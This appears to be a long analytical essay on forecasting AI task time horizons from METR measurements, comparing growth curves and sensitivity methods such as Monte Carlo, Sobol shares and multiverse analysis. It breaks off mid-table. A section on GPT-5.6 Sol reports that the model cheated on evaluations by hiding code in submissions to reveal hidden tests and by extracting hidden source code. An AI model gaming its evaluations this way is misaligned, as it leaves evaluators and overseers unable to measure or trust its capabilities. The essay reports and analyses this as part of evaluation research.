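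Those results rule out only particular ceilings, so a later one remains possible. Ceilings are hard to locate, as titotal had already found when examining the *AI 2027* forecasters' other method, which began with RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had fitted an S-curve to those scores with a guessed maximum of 2.0. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fit suggested that AI had nearly reached it already, which titotal did not believe either.

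### Slower growth in computing power

A forecaster can also ask what would cause a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the horizon to the computing power that companies use for training and experiments. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments. Both the horizon and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From these assumptions they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

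$$\text{future horizon growth}=\frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}\times\text{future compute growth}$$

If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the horizon. Applying this relationship to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, moves the date when the 50% horizon reaches one month from 2029 to 2033. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the simple trend implies. Its delay is longer because it starts lower, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

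To test whether a given increase in computing power always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training. The returns seemed to fall slightly for the largest models. When they included that slight decline, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

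The model's main weakness is that its assumptions exclude the feedback that the AI Futures Project relies on. If AI systems that do research can improve algorithms without many more experiments, progress could speed up even as growth in computing power slows. Human researchers make less difference, since halving the growth in computing power still cut horizon growth by about 45% when Whitfill and colleagues added them to the model.

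Their forecast dates also went out of date quickly because they extended the seven-month trend. Month-long tasks are about two doublings away from 40 hours in November 2026. They would arrive in early 2028 even if the doubling time immediately lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2.

A slowdown matters more for distant goals. Suppose the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until the start of 2029 and then doubles to 7.2 months. Year-long tasks arrive in July 2028, before the slowdown, so their date does not change. A horizon of 125 working years moves from about September 2030 to May 2032.

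### What METR's data can tell apart

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares several curve shapes. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Unlike METR's standard method, the analysis separately estimates how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

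The analysis then fits four curves to the models' abilities over time. On the linear curve, horizons double about every 4.3 months. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve flattens. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts for a 50% horizon differ. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
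|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Among the three curves that keep rising, the choice of shape moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 10 months and the date for a 125-year horizon by 31 months. The analysis also included a curve that, like the one in *AI 2027*, reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed close to the analyst's prior assumption, so METR's results contain almost no information about when, or whether, horizons become infinite.

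The same analysis also tests the starting value, using two definitions of an 80% horizon. The first is the task length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for their length. The second is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of that length picked at random, including unusually hard ones. The second definition gives horizons at least ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the linear curve, the horizon is 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second.

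The post concludes that using the shorter horizons changes forecasts by no more than about a year, but in its own results this delays the two goals by 10 to 14 months on the accelerating curves and by 20 months on the linear one. The 20-month delay follows from the 26-fold gap, which is 4.7 doublings of 4.3 months each. The delay is about half as long on the quadratic curve, where later doublings take less time.

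The size of that gap is the weakest part of the analysis. The model treats METR's estimated task lengths as exact, so errors in them can show up as real differences in difficulty. This also makes the intervals in the table too narrow. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that separated estimated lengths from measured ones. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter.

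Kwa objected that the main analysis left out METR's oldest models. He expected the full record since 2019 to favour the linear curve or a power law that bends only slightly. When the analyst added the older results, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted a visible kink in 2024 poorly. If a change in training methods caused the kink, a single smooth curve may be the wrong description.

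Another year of results has not shown whether growth is steady or accelerating. Starting from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with an initial doubling time of 3.5 months, the horizon after 12 months would be about 57 hours under steady growth and about 84 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 40 hours reported in November is below both forecasts, but given METR's usual margin of error, neither is clearly wrong.

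By November 2027 the two curves would be far enough apart to distinguish, at roughly 600 hours and 11,000 hours. METR would need much longer tasks to measure the difference, and longer tasks cost more to build and time. In AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo worried that METR might have nearly given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when the measurements could show whether growth was steady or heading for infinity.

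## Methods for testing sensitivity

Forecasters can't yet tell from METR's measurements whether growth is steady or accelerating, so they can only change their assumptions and see how far the forecast date moves. They can change one input at a time or many at once. A small forecast is enough to compare these methods.

Suppose AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, roughly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and the goal is an 80% horizon of one month, or 167 hours. Reaching that goal takes 7.4 doublings. Lifland put the doubling time at 4.5 months when AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in early 2026, and at that rate the goal is 33 months away.

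All three inputs are uncertain, and a *standard deviation* measures how far each estimate typically is from the truth. In this example, the standard deviation is a factor of two (one doubling) for the starting value, a factor of eight (three doublings) for the goal, and 25% (about five weeks) for the doubling time. The goal is the most uncertain because nobody has observed which horizon corresponds to the ability the forecaster cares about.

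### One input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and hold the others at their central values. The table shows the effect of moving each input one standard deviation up and down.

| Input | Low value | Months to goal | High value | Months to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 30 minutes | 38 | 2 hours | 29 |
| Goal | 21 hours | 20 | 1,340 hours | 47 |
| Doubling time | 3.4 months | 25 | 5.6 months | 42 |

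A *tornado chart* draws each pair of results as a horizontal bar and puts the longest at the top, so the bars narrow like a funnel. Here the goal's bar is 27 months long, the doubling time's is 17 and the starting value's is 9. The arithmetic is easy to check, and the chart shows where better evidence would help most. But a bar's length depends on the range the forecaster chose as well as on the model. If the forecaster had allowed only a factor of two for the goal, the goal's bar would be as short as the starting value's.

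The method also misses the effect of changing inputs together. If the goal is eight times higher and the doubling time is 25% longer, the forecast is 25 months later than the central one, but the two separate delays add up to only 22 months. Neither bar includes the other three months, which arise because the additional doublings also take longer.

The effect of changing one input can also depend on the values of the others. When Kokotajlo switched the AI Futures Model to steady growth, his date for the Automated Coder was 2034. Others who made the same switch got 2042 and 2049, presumably because they used different settings or another version of the model.

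A related method is to find the value at which a conclusion changes. Suppose the forecaster concludes that AI will reach the goal within three years. Three years allows eight doublings at 4.5 months each, so the conclusion fails if the starting value is below 39 minutes or the goal is above 256 hours. It also fails if the doubling time is longer than 4.9 months. These values are all well within one standard deviation of the forecaster's estimates, so the conclusion is fragile.

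A flip value is the input value at which a forecast's conclusion changes. Readers can compare it with their own estimate without accepting the forecaster's ranges. However, it does not show how likely the conclusion is to fail, and errors too small to change the conclusion individually can change it in combination. A starting value of 50 minutes, a goal of 190 hours or a doubling time of 4.65 months would each still put the goal less than three years away, but all three together put it slightly more than three years away.

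### Scenarios and simulation

A *scenario* changes several inputs together to fit one story. In a slow scenario, a chip shortage might lengthen the doubling time to 5.6 months, and real projects might turn out to need a horizon of 1,340 hours. The goal would then be almost five years away. Scenarios can also change the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the goal is 24 months away instead of 33.

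Scenarios don't show how likely they are, and one made of moderately pessimistic assumptions can be extremely unlikely as a whole. For example, an input that follows a bell curve has about a 16% chance of being at least one standard deviation worse than expected. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are that bad is 0.4%.

*Monte Carlo simulation* deals with this by drawing every input at random from its own distribution, calculating a date from them and repeating the process thousands of times. In the example, if the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, 80% of the dates fall between about 14 and 57 months from now. About 58% of the simulations reach the goal within three years. In about 1% of them, the goal is below the starting value, which would mean AI had already reached it. If the forecaster knows this is false, the distributions need correcting.

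With 10,000 simulations, the 58% figure varies by only about a percentage point by chance. Running more simulations would make it more precise but no more reliable, because most of the error comes from the distributions the forecaster chose. One way to test their effect is to change a single distribution and rerun the simulations, as in the second set of simulations of Davidson's takeoff model that Epoch AI published.

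### Which inputs supply the variance

A simulation shows how uncertain the date is but not which input is responsible. For small errors, the variance of the date is approximately

$$\text{Var}(T)\approx D^2\sigma_S^2+D^2\sigma_G^2+N^2\sigma_D^2$$

Here *D* is the doubling time and *N* is the number of doublings. The standard deviations of the starting value and the goal, *σ*_S and *σ*_G, are in doublings, and that of the doubling time, *σ*_D, is in months. The three terms are 20, 182 and 69, for a total variance of 272 and a standard deviation of about 16 months. The starting value accounts for about 7% of the variance, the goal 67% and the doubling time 26%.

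The ranking changes with the distance to the goal, because an error in the doubling time repeats with every doubling. In the table, only the goal changes and the standard deviations stay the same. The last column shows the split if the forecaster sets the goal exactly, for example by asking only when METR will measure an eight-hour horizon.

| Goal | Doublings | Starting value | Goal | Doubling time | Starting value and doubling time, if the goal is exact |
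|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 9% | 85% | 5% | 64% and 36% |
| 167 hours | 7.4 | 7% | 67% | 26% | 23% and 77% |
| 125 working years | 17.9 | 3% | 30% | 67% | 5% and 95% |

With these standard deviations, uncertainty about the doubling time matters more than uncertainty about the starting value when the goal is more than four doublings away, and more than uncertainty about the goal when it is more than 12 doublings away. When the goal is exact and nearby, the starting value matters most. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will pass an eight-hour test should therefore get better measurements of today's AI, while one forecasting when AI will replace a company's programmers should first work out what time horizon that requires.

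*Sobol variance shares*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, give a similar breakdown without assuming that errors are small. The share for an input *X* is

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big(E[T\mid X]\big)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The analyst fixes *X* at one value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as *X* changes. In the example, the starting value accounts for about 7% of the variance, the goal for 64% and the doubling time for 24%. The remaining 4 or 5% comes from interactions, mostly from distant goals combined with slow doublings. The total share also counts an input's interactions, which raises the doubling time's share to about 29%. Variance shares are less helpful when a few extreme dates dominate the variance, as they can in models where AI sometimes takes centuries to arrive.

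These shares take a lot of computation to calculate for large models. With 33 inputs and 1,000 samples, a common design takes 35,000 runs. *Morris screening* is a way to find the inputs that matter with fewer runs. It starts from a random combination of values, changes the inputs one after another until each has changed once, and repeats this from other random starting points. Twenty such paths through 33 inputs take 680 runs.

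For each input, the analyst records the average size of its effect and how much that effect varies from one set of input values to another. In the example, halving the starting value delays the date by one doubling time, which is between 3.4 and 5.6 months if the doubling time stays within one standard deviation. Lengthening the doubling time by five weeks adds 4 to 13 months, depending on the other two inputs. Variation this large is a sign that the input interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. In the 15-nanosecond test of the *AI 2027* model, the starting value mattered little in some runs and a great deal in others, so Morris screening would have shown large variation in its effect. However, the method only ranks the inputs and does not divide the variance among them.

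All these calculations are misleading if the inputs are correlated. If METR overstates the newest model's horizon, for example, the starting value is too high and the doubling time too short. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two inputs, the variance in the example rises from 272 to 309. The additional 37 can't be attributed to either input alone, so the three shares no longer add up to 100%.

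A correlation can also reduce the variance. If slow contractors inflate both the starting value and the goal, much of the error cancels, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance to 211. Changing only one would test combinations that rarely occur.

### Resampling the measurements

The *bootstrap*, the resampling method behind METR's confidence intervals, avoids part of this problem. The forecaster repeats the whole forecast on each resampled data set. Each repetition produces its own starting value and growth rate, which preserves the correlation between them.

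Kwa and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to test when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month. In separate tests, they resampled the tasks, the repeated attempts and the AI models. In another test, they multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the spread of human completion times. They also tried ten combinations of settings for regularization and weighting similar tasks. For each source of noise, they made 10,000 altered versions of the data and calculated a date from each.

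The central date was mid-2029. The paper's discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, though its introduction puts the upper end a year later. The interval is narrow because the growth rate is well measured. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so eight doublings would take 3.6 to 5.3 years.

Kwa and colleagues warned that the test excluded future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of their uncertainty. The trend then changed, and from the 40-hour time horizon reported in November 2026, even a seven-month doubling time leads to month-long tasks before the test's interval begins. They had also extrapolated the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone, which gave about a 50% chance that AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this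 forecast because it rested on only seven leading models, but it has been the better one so far.

A bootstrap captures only the uncertainty that comes from whatever the analyst resamples. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents and the software business, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's 50% and 80% horizons, once using models since 2019 and once using models since 2023. It resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the forecast dates for day-, week-, month- and year-long tasks. Because the paper resamples models and not tasks, these ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error in a horizon. The fits also exclude models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, so the strongest models do not affect the trend.

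Bootstrapping cannot correct a systematic error in the data. If every recorded time for a long task is three times too high, every resampled data set contains the same error.

### Running every defensible choice

Many inputs are decisions rather than measurements, such as which years to include or which curve to fit. A *multiverse analysis* lists the defensible options for each decision and runs every combination. In the example, a forecaster might accept starting values of one or two hours, since some reasonable curves give 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The goal might be 167 hours, or 500 if contractors take three times as long as experienced staff. METR's three reference periods give doubling times of about 2.9, 4.3 and 6.5 months for the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

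These options produce 12 forecasts, ranging from 19 to 58 months. Whether a forecast falls within three years depends mostly on the reference period. All four forecasts based on growth since 2024 do, and all four based on growth since 2019 are longer. Of those based on growth since 2023, only the one that combines the lower starting value with the higher goal exceeds three years.

Seven of the 12 forecasts, or 58%, reach the goal in time. This happens to match the Monte Carlo figure, but here it is not a probability, because there is no reason to assume the 12 combinations are equally plausible. Adding another slow growth rate to the list would lower the percentage without any new evidence.

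Kwa and colleagues made many such changes one at a time. They used the best or worst human time for each task, removed the machine-learning research tasks, gave AI partial credit, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They found the results largely robust. A multiverse analysis would also have tested combinations of these changes, which can affect the results differently than single changes do, as happened with METR's three corrections to Opus 4.6.

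An analyst can narrow the multiverse by checking which versions predict best. Nguyen and Fithian compared statistical models of METR's results using *scoring rules*, which give a model a better score when it assigned a high probability to what happened. This is better than weighting every version equally, but it only tests predictions about tasks and AI systems that METR has already measured. A multiverse also cannot include an option that none of the analysts thought of.

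### Hindcasts

Of these methods, only the *hindcast* compares a forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond used it to set the width of their ranges. The forecaster must hide the later data both when choosing the method and when fitting it, because otherwise hindsight can influence choices such as the reference period.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much their trend depended on its starting date by adding earlier models. They first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on longer tasks and found that horizons doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, so the team thought the record was too short to trust. They then created a set of very short tasks to measure models going back to GPT-2. With models up to 2025 included, the doubling time was 172 days on the longer tasks and 207 days for the whole record. The difference was within the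 margin of error, but over four years it adds up to 1.4 doublings.

*The Customer Is the Builder* uses a hindcast, fitting the trend to models released before coding agents took off and comparing the result with later models. The paper notes that this cannot validate the future path. For a forecast several years ahead, the AI record is long enough for only one or two separate test periods, so a method can pass by luck. Hindcasts are weakest where a forecast depends on something new, such as AI doing most AI research.

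### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has published a sensitivity analysis of its own model, which has 33 parameters. The date of the Automated Coder depends most on whether successive doublings get easier. The present doubling time and the time horizon that an Automated Coder requires also have large effects. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, improves as effective compute grows.

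An input can rank highly because the model responds strongly to it or because its value is very uncertain. One input to the second stage is how fast research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but the same computing power for experiments. Its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201, so even a modest response produces a wide spread of dates. Better evidence about the input could narrow that spread, whereas a strong response to a well-known input comes from the model's structure.

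Changing one input can also affect a later stage indirectly. One user found that superintelligence came 2.7 years after the Automated Coder when each doubling was 10% easier, but more than four years after it under steady growth. This is probably because steady growth delays the Automated Coder until a time when the model assumes computing power is growing more slowly. A ranking of inputs by their effect on the second stage would therefore also reflect any delay they cause in the first.

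AI Futures Project runs Monte Carlo simulations with some correlations built in. For example, if AI improves quickly at coding in a simulation, its research taste tends to improve quickly as well. Improvements in research taste alone would accelerate progress at least as aggressively as the median case of the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that produce a superhuman coder in 2027. Looking at what the runs with a particular outcome have in common is useful in any simulation because it shows which assumptions tend to produce that outcome.

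The forecasters adjust the model's distribution before settling on their final forecasts. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

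### Eight parameters instead of 33

A reader complained that so many parameters required trust in whoever had estimated them. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, answers part of that objection. Its eight parameters describe two relationships:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f=\sigma\big(v(\log(CS)-\log E)\big)$$

In the first equation, *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research that AI has automated. People do only the work that AI can't, so *L* is divided by 1 − *f*. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much more research the company gets from extra labour and computing power.

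The parameter *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If software becomes ten times more efficient and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves when *β* is 0.3, the low end of Kwa's range, and falls to a tenth when *β* is 1, the high end.

The second equation converts effective compute, *CS*, into the share of work that AI can automate, where *E* is the effective compute at which that share is half. Raising the share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by *e*^(1/*v*). Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiplier could be between about 4.5 and 67.

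One analysis drew the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, which have firm upper and lower limits. To test one input, it set that input to a series of values, drew the others at random each time, and recorded the median year of 99% automation. This is better than holding the others at their central values because it shows the input's effect across many combinations of the others, but it hides interactions between inputs.

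Only *β* and 1/*v* changed the median date much. With *β* at 0.9, the median stayed at 2034. Slow automation delayed it to 2036, but only when 1/*v* was above 3.6 (a 37-fold increase in effective compute). The degree to which research depends on labour rather than computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model.

Dates after 2036 require high values of both 1/*v* and *β*, which are rare when the two are drawn independently. If each distribution peaks in the middle of its range, 1/*v* is above 3.6 in about 10% of draws and *β* is above 0.9 in about 4%, so both happen in only 0.4%. If the same obstacles that make software hard to improve also make research hard to automate, the combination is more likely than 0.4%, and the simulations produce too few late dates.

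Lifland liked the idea of a model based on uplift but told Kwa that this one seemed "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. He also doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the range much. Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than the model's output, although he had no carefully considered probabilities.

Kwa defended the steep rise in automation by starting from the AI Futures Project's website, which gave AI's coding uplift at the start of 2026 as 1.6. In his model, that means AI had automated 37.5% of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, automation was rising quickly. Lifland then realised that the website was out of date and that the uplift should have been 1.8, which means 44% of the work was automated.

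The correction strengthens Kwa's case but shows how much his calculation depends on the starting value. If effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, automation reaches 95% about 3.9 years after the start of 2026 with the first figure and 2.7 years with the second. Nobody had measured either figure in a controlled study, so Lifland's doubt about how much uplift narrows the range is reasonable for now. After talking, Kwa and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly be a better basis than time horizons by the end of 2026.

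### When a narrow spread misleads

Monte Carlo draws vary a forecast's inputs but not its equations. Under steady growth, the worked example has a standard deviation of about 16 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same uncertainties in the starting value, the goal and the first doubling time give a standard deviation of about 9 months. The range narrows because errors in the starting value and the goal matter less on an accelerating curve, not because the forecaster has learned anything new about AI. If that curve is wrong, the narrower range understates the uncertainty.

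Simulating a single model, however many times, cannot show how much its forecast would change if the model worked differently. The AI Futures Project's revision shows that this change can be large. Its December 2025 model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the median date of the *AI 2027* model it replaced. The same forecasters built both models, but changes to how the model worked moved their dates more than new evidence since April did.

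A forecaster can reduce the problem by assigning probabilities to several model structures, as in the *AI 2027* model, which has three shapes of growth, or by reporting a separate range for each structure. The results still cover only the structures the forecaster included. In Kwa's model, for example, computing power and staff follow the same fixed schedule in every simulation, so the results do not cover a slowdown deeper than the one in that schedule.

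Andrea Saltelli, who helped develop variance-based sensitivity analysis, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called *sensitivity auditing*. It covers the whole process of producing a forecast, including who made the model and why, what they left out, and whether the numbers are more precise than the evidence allows. Its rules include looking for assumptions that the modellers took for granted and for inputs whose uncertainty they understated. Understating uncertainty can make an uninformative result look useful. The fixed 15-minute starting value and the fixed 10% speed-up in the first *AI 2027* model would have failed such an audit regardless of the simulation results.

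Auditors also check whether the model answers the question people will use it for, because a model can pass every numerical test and still answer a different one. *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, gives software companies the dates when a trend line crosses a working month, but warns that these dates don't predict when customers will stop buying software and have AI build it instead.

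## How disputed starting values are reported and defended

Outsiders can check a forecast only if the publisher of its starting value also discloses the choices behind it. Evaluators usually report a time horizon as a single value with an interval. When the value is disputed, they have also reported lower bounds, several values under different scoring rules, or success rates without a time horizon.

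METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's chart shows this interval only when a visitor moves the cursor over the model's dot. From the dots alone, the best horizon appears to have doubled in the two months after GPT-5.2. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower bound, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few failures to limit the estimate from above. A forecaster who uses 12 hours without the interval therefore mainly ignores the possibility that the goal is closer than it looks.

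In a February progress report, METR (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated, and it later reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For a given growth rate, a forecaster can use a lower bound on the starting value to calculate the latest date for reaching a goal, but not the earliest. METR's bound is itself uncertain, since the 95% interval began at 8.5 hours.

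OpenAI avoids the problem by giving success rates for bands of task length. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. These figures need no fitted curve and cover only the tasks tested, but a forecaster would have to fit a curve to use them in the arrival formula. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models.

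### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none robust. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

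METR normally marks such attempts as failures. The table shows the 50% horizon under that rule and two others, and the dates each implies if horizons double every 3.6 months from 26 June 2026, the date of the report.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | August 2027 | September 2028 |
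| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 | December 2027 |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | already reached | by May 2027 |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. For any goal not yet reached, that shifts the forecast date by more than 16 months at the newer doubling time and 32 months at the older one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the low value makes Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, while the high value, 270 hours, is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

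The interval for the usual rule has an upper limit of 40 hours, well below both other values. METR's resampling varies the tasks and attempts but keeps the scoring rule fixed.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. It cheats in three attempts, and of the other five, three succeed and two fail. Its success rate is 38% if METR counts cheating as failure, 60% if it discards those attempts, and 75% if it counts cheating as success. When this happens on several of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at very different task lengths depending on the rule.

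Marking cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while marking it as success assumes it could have. Discarding cheating attempts assumes the honest ones are a fair sample, which is wrong if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

Which of the three choices is cautious depends on the claim. Counting cheating as failure is cautious for someone arguing that AI has become very capable, but it is the least cautious choice for someone arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

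METR used other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That approach is reasonable when data are poor, but a forecaster who then chooses 11.3 hours because it fits the trend cannot also count it as evidence for the trend. If evaluators treated every surprisingly high result as a measurement problem, they would be slow to notice a real acceleration.

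Later results favour the low value. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a late-June horizon of 11.3 hours grows to about 29 hours by 20 November, and one of 71 hours grows to about 180. The horizon reported in November for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite between June and November.

OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

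### What outside critics found

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in roughly that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes, and a few successes on those six tasks would have lengthened it. The task topics were also public, so a company could have raised its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

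In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher wrote that METR had deliberately made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000 on timing people on tasks.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, focuses on the people who attempted the tasks, whom METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 286 successful attempts in the first study average about three per task on HCAST, the main collection of longer tasks. But according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only 110 of the 189 tasks in the full HCAST collection had even one successful human attempt. For the rest, the task's creator or someone familiar with the task estimated its length.

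Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more. But METR also offered the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would gain $100 by taking an extra hour but risk losing a $400 bonus. Stalling for that hour pays only if it lowers their chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With three people per task, that chance averages one in three. People who expected to lose the bonus still had an incentive to work slowly, but the incentive was weaker overall than Witkin suggests.

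Witkin's statistical objection is stronger. METR's published intervals treat each task's human completion time as exact, and he expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for the small number of attempts and for tasks that no human had completed. The intervals for AI horizons widened by only 14%. A consistent error would matter more, because if the people METR timed were all too slow or too fast by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which makes AI look more capable than METR reported.

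Witkin also thinks METR gave too little prominence to realism. In the first study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues there is a strong case for treating this as the main result. That would have lowered the starting value but not necessarily changed the growth rate, since METR found similar improvement on both halves. In November, METR added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said much more work was needed.

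No human had completed the HCAST contributor's task under METR's supervision, so METR based its time estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor believed the tester had been honest but distrusted the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

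But the results hardly changed when the contributor removed every task with an estimated length. The trend across the whole record still reached month-long tasks before 2030, and the trend across models since GPT-4o reached them by 2028.

The contributor's next test, which kept only HCAST tasks that had never been public, first gave a date of 2039. METR's researchers suspected a mistake and found that the test had also removed METR's shortest tasks, although these were private too. Without them, models from before 2023 completed none of the tasks and therefore had no horizon, so the trend covered only two years. Restoring the short tasks moved the date to mid-2030. One researcher estimated that fewer tasks and a shorter record had made the slope about seven times more uncertain. The contributor corrected the post and acknowledged that showing METR the numbers first would have been better.

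### The defence that the slope matters more than the level

A lead researcher at METR gave its main answer to such criticism in a January note. The argument has three premises:

- The long-run doubling time, and the date it implies for month-long tasks, matter more than any one model's horizon.
- Random errors in human completion times have little effect on the trend.
- The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length is small compared with the whole range.

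The conclusion is that errors in the level barely change the trend. METR had made a similar claim about dates in its first study. It argued that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to AI that could do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The claim that AI will reach month-long tasks within ten years holds up well against a tenfold error in the starting value. OpenAI's o1 had a measured horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of month-long tasks. At the study's doubling time of 207 days, that gap would take 4.5 years to close. If the true horizon was a tenth of that measurement, the gap was 11.3 doublings and would take 6.4 years, which is still under ten years but would miss a five-year deadline.

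The general argument depends on whether the error is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose METR measured *N* doublings between an early model and a recent one, and overstated the recent model's horizon by *k* times as much as the early one's. If *D* is the measured doubling time, the true doubling time is

$$D_{\text{true}}=D\times\frac{N}{N-\log_2 k}$$

METR is right that overstated task lengths have little effect on the doubling time. If METR overstates every task length by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. If the overstatement grows threefold across METR's whole range of lengths, which is 13.3 doublings, the true doubling time is only 14% longer than the measured one.

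The argument is weaker for short records and for dates. The table uses two trend lines that end at Claude Opus 4.5, one starting from GPT-2 (a three-second horizon) and the other from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. It compares two errors. In the first, every task length is three times too high. In the second, METR overestimated only the long tasks, so early horizons are correct but the Opus 4.5 horizon is three times too high. The goal is a year-long task, measured in true hours.

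| Line from | Measured doubling time | True doubling time if only long tasks are wrong | Delay if all lengths are wrong | Delay if only long tasks are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
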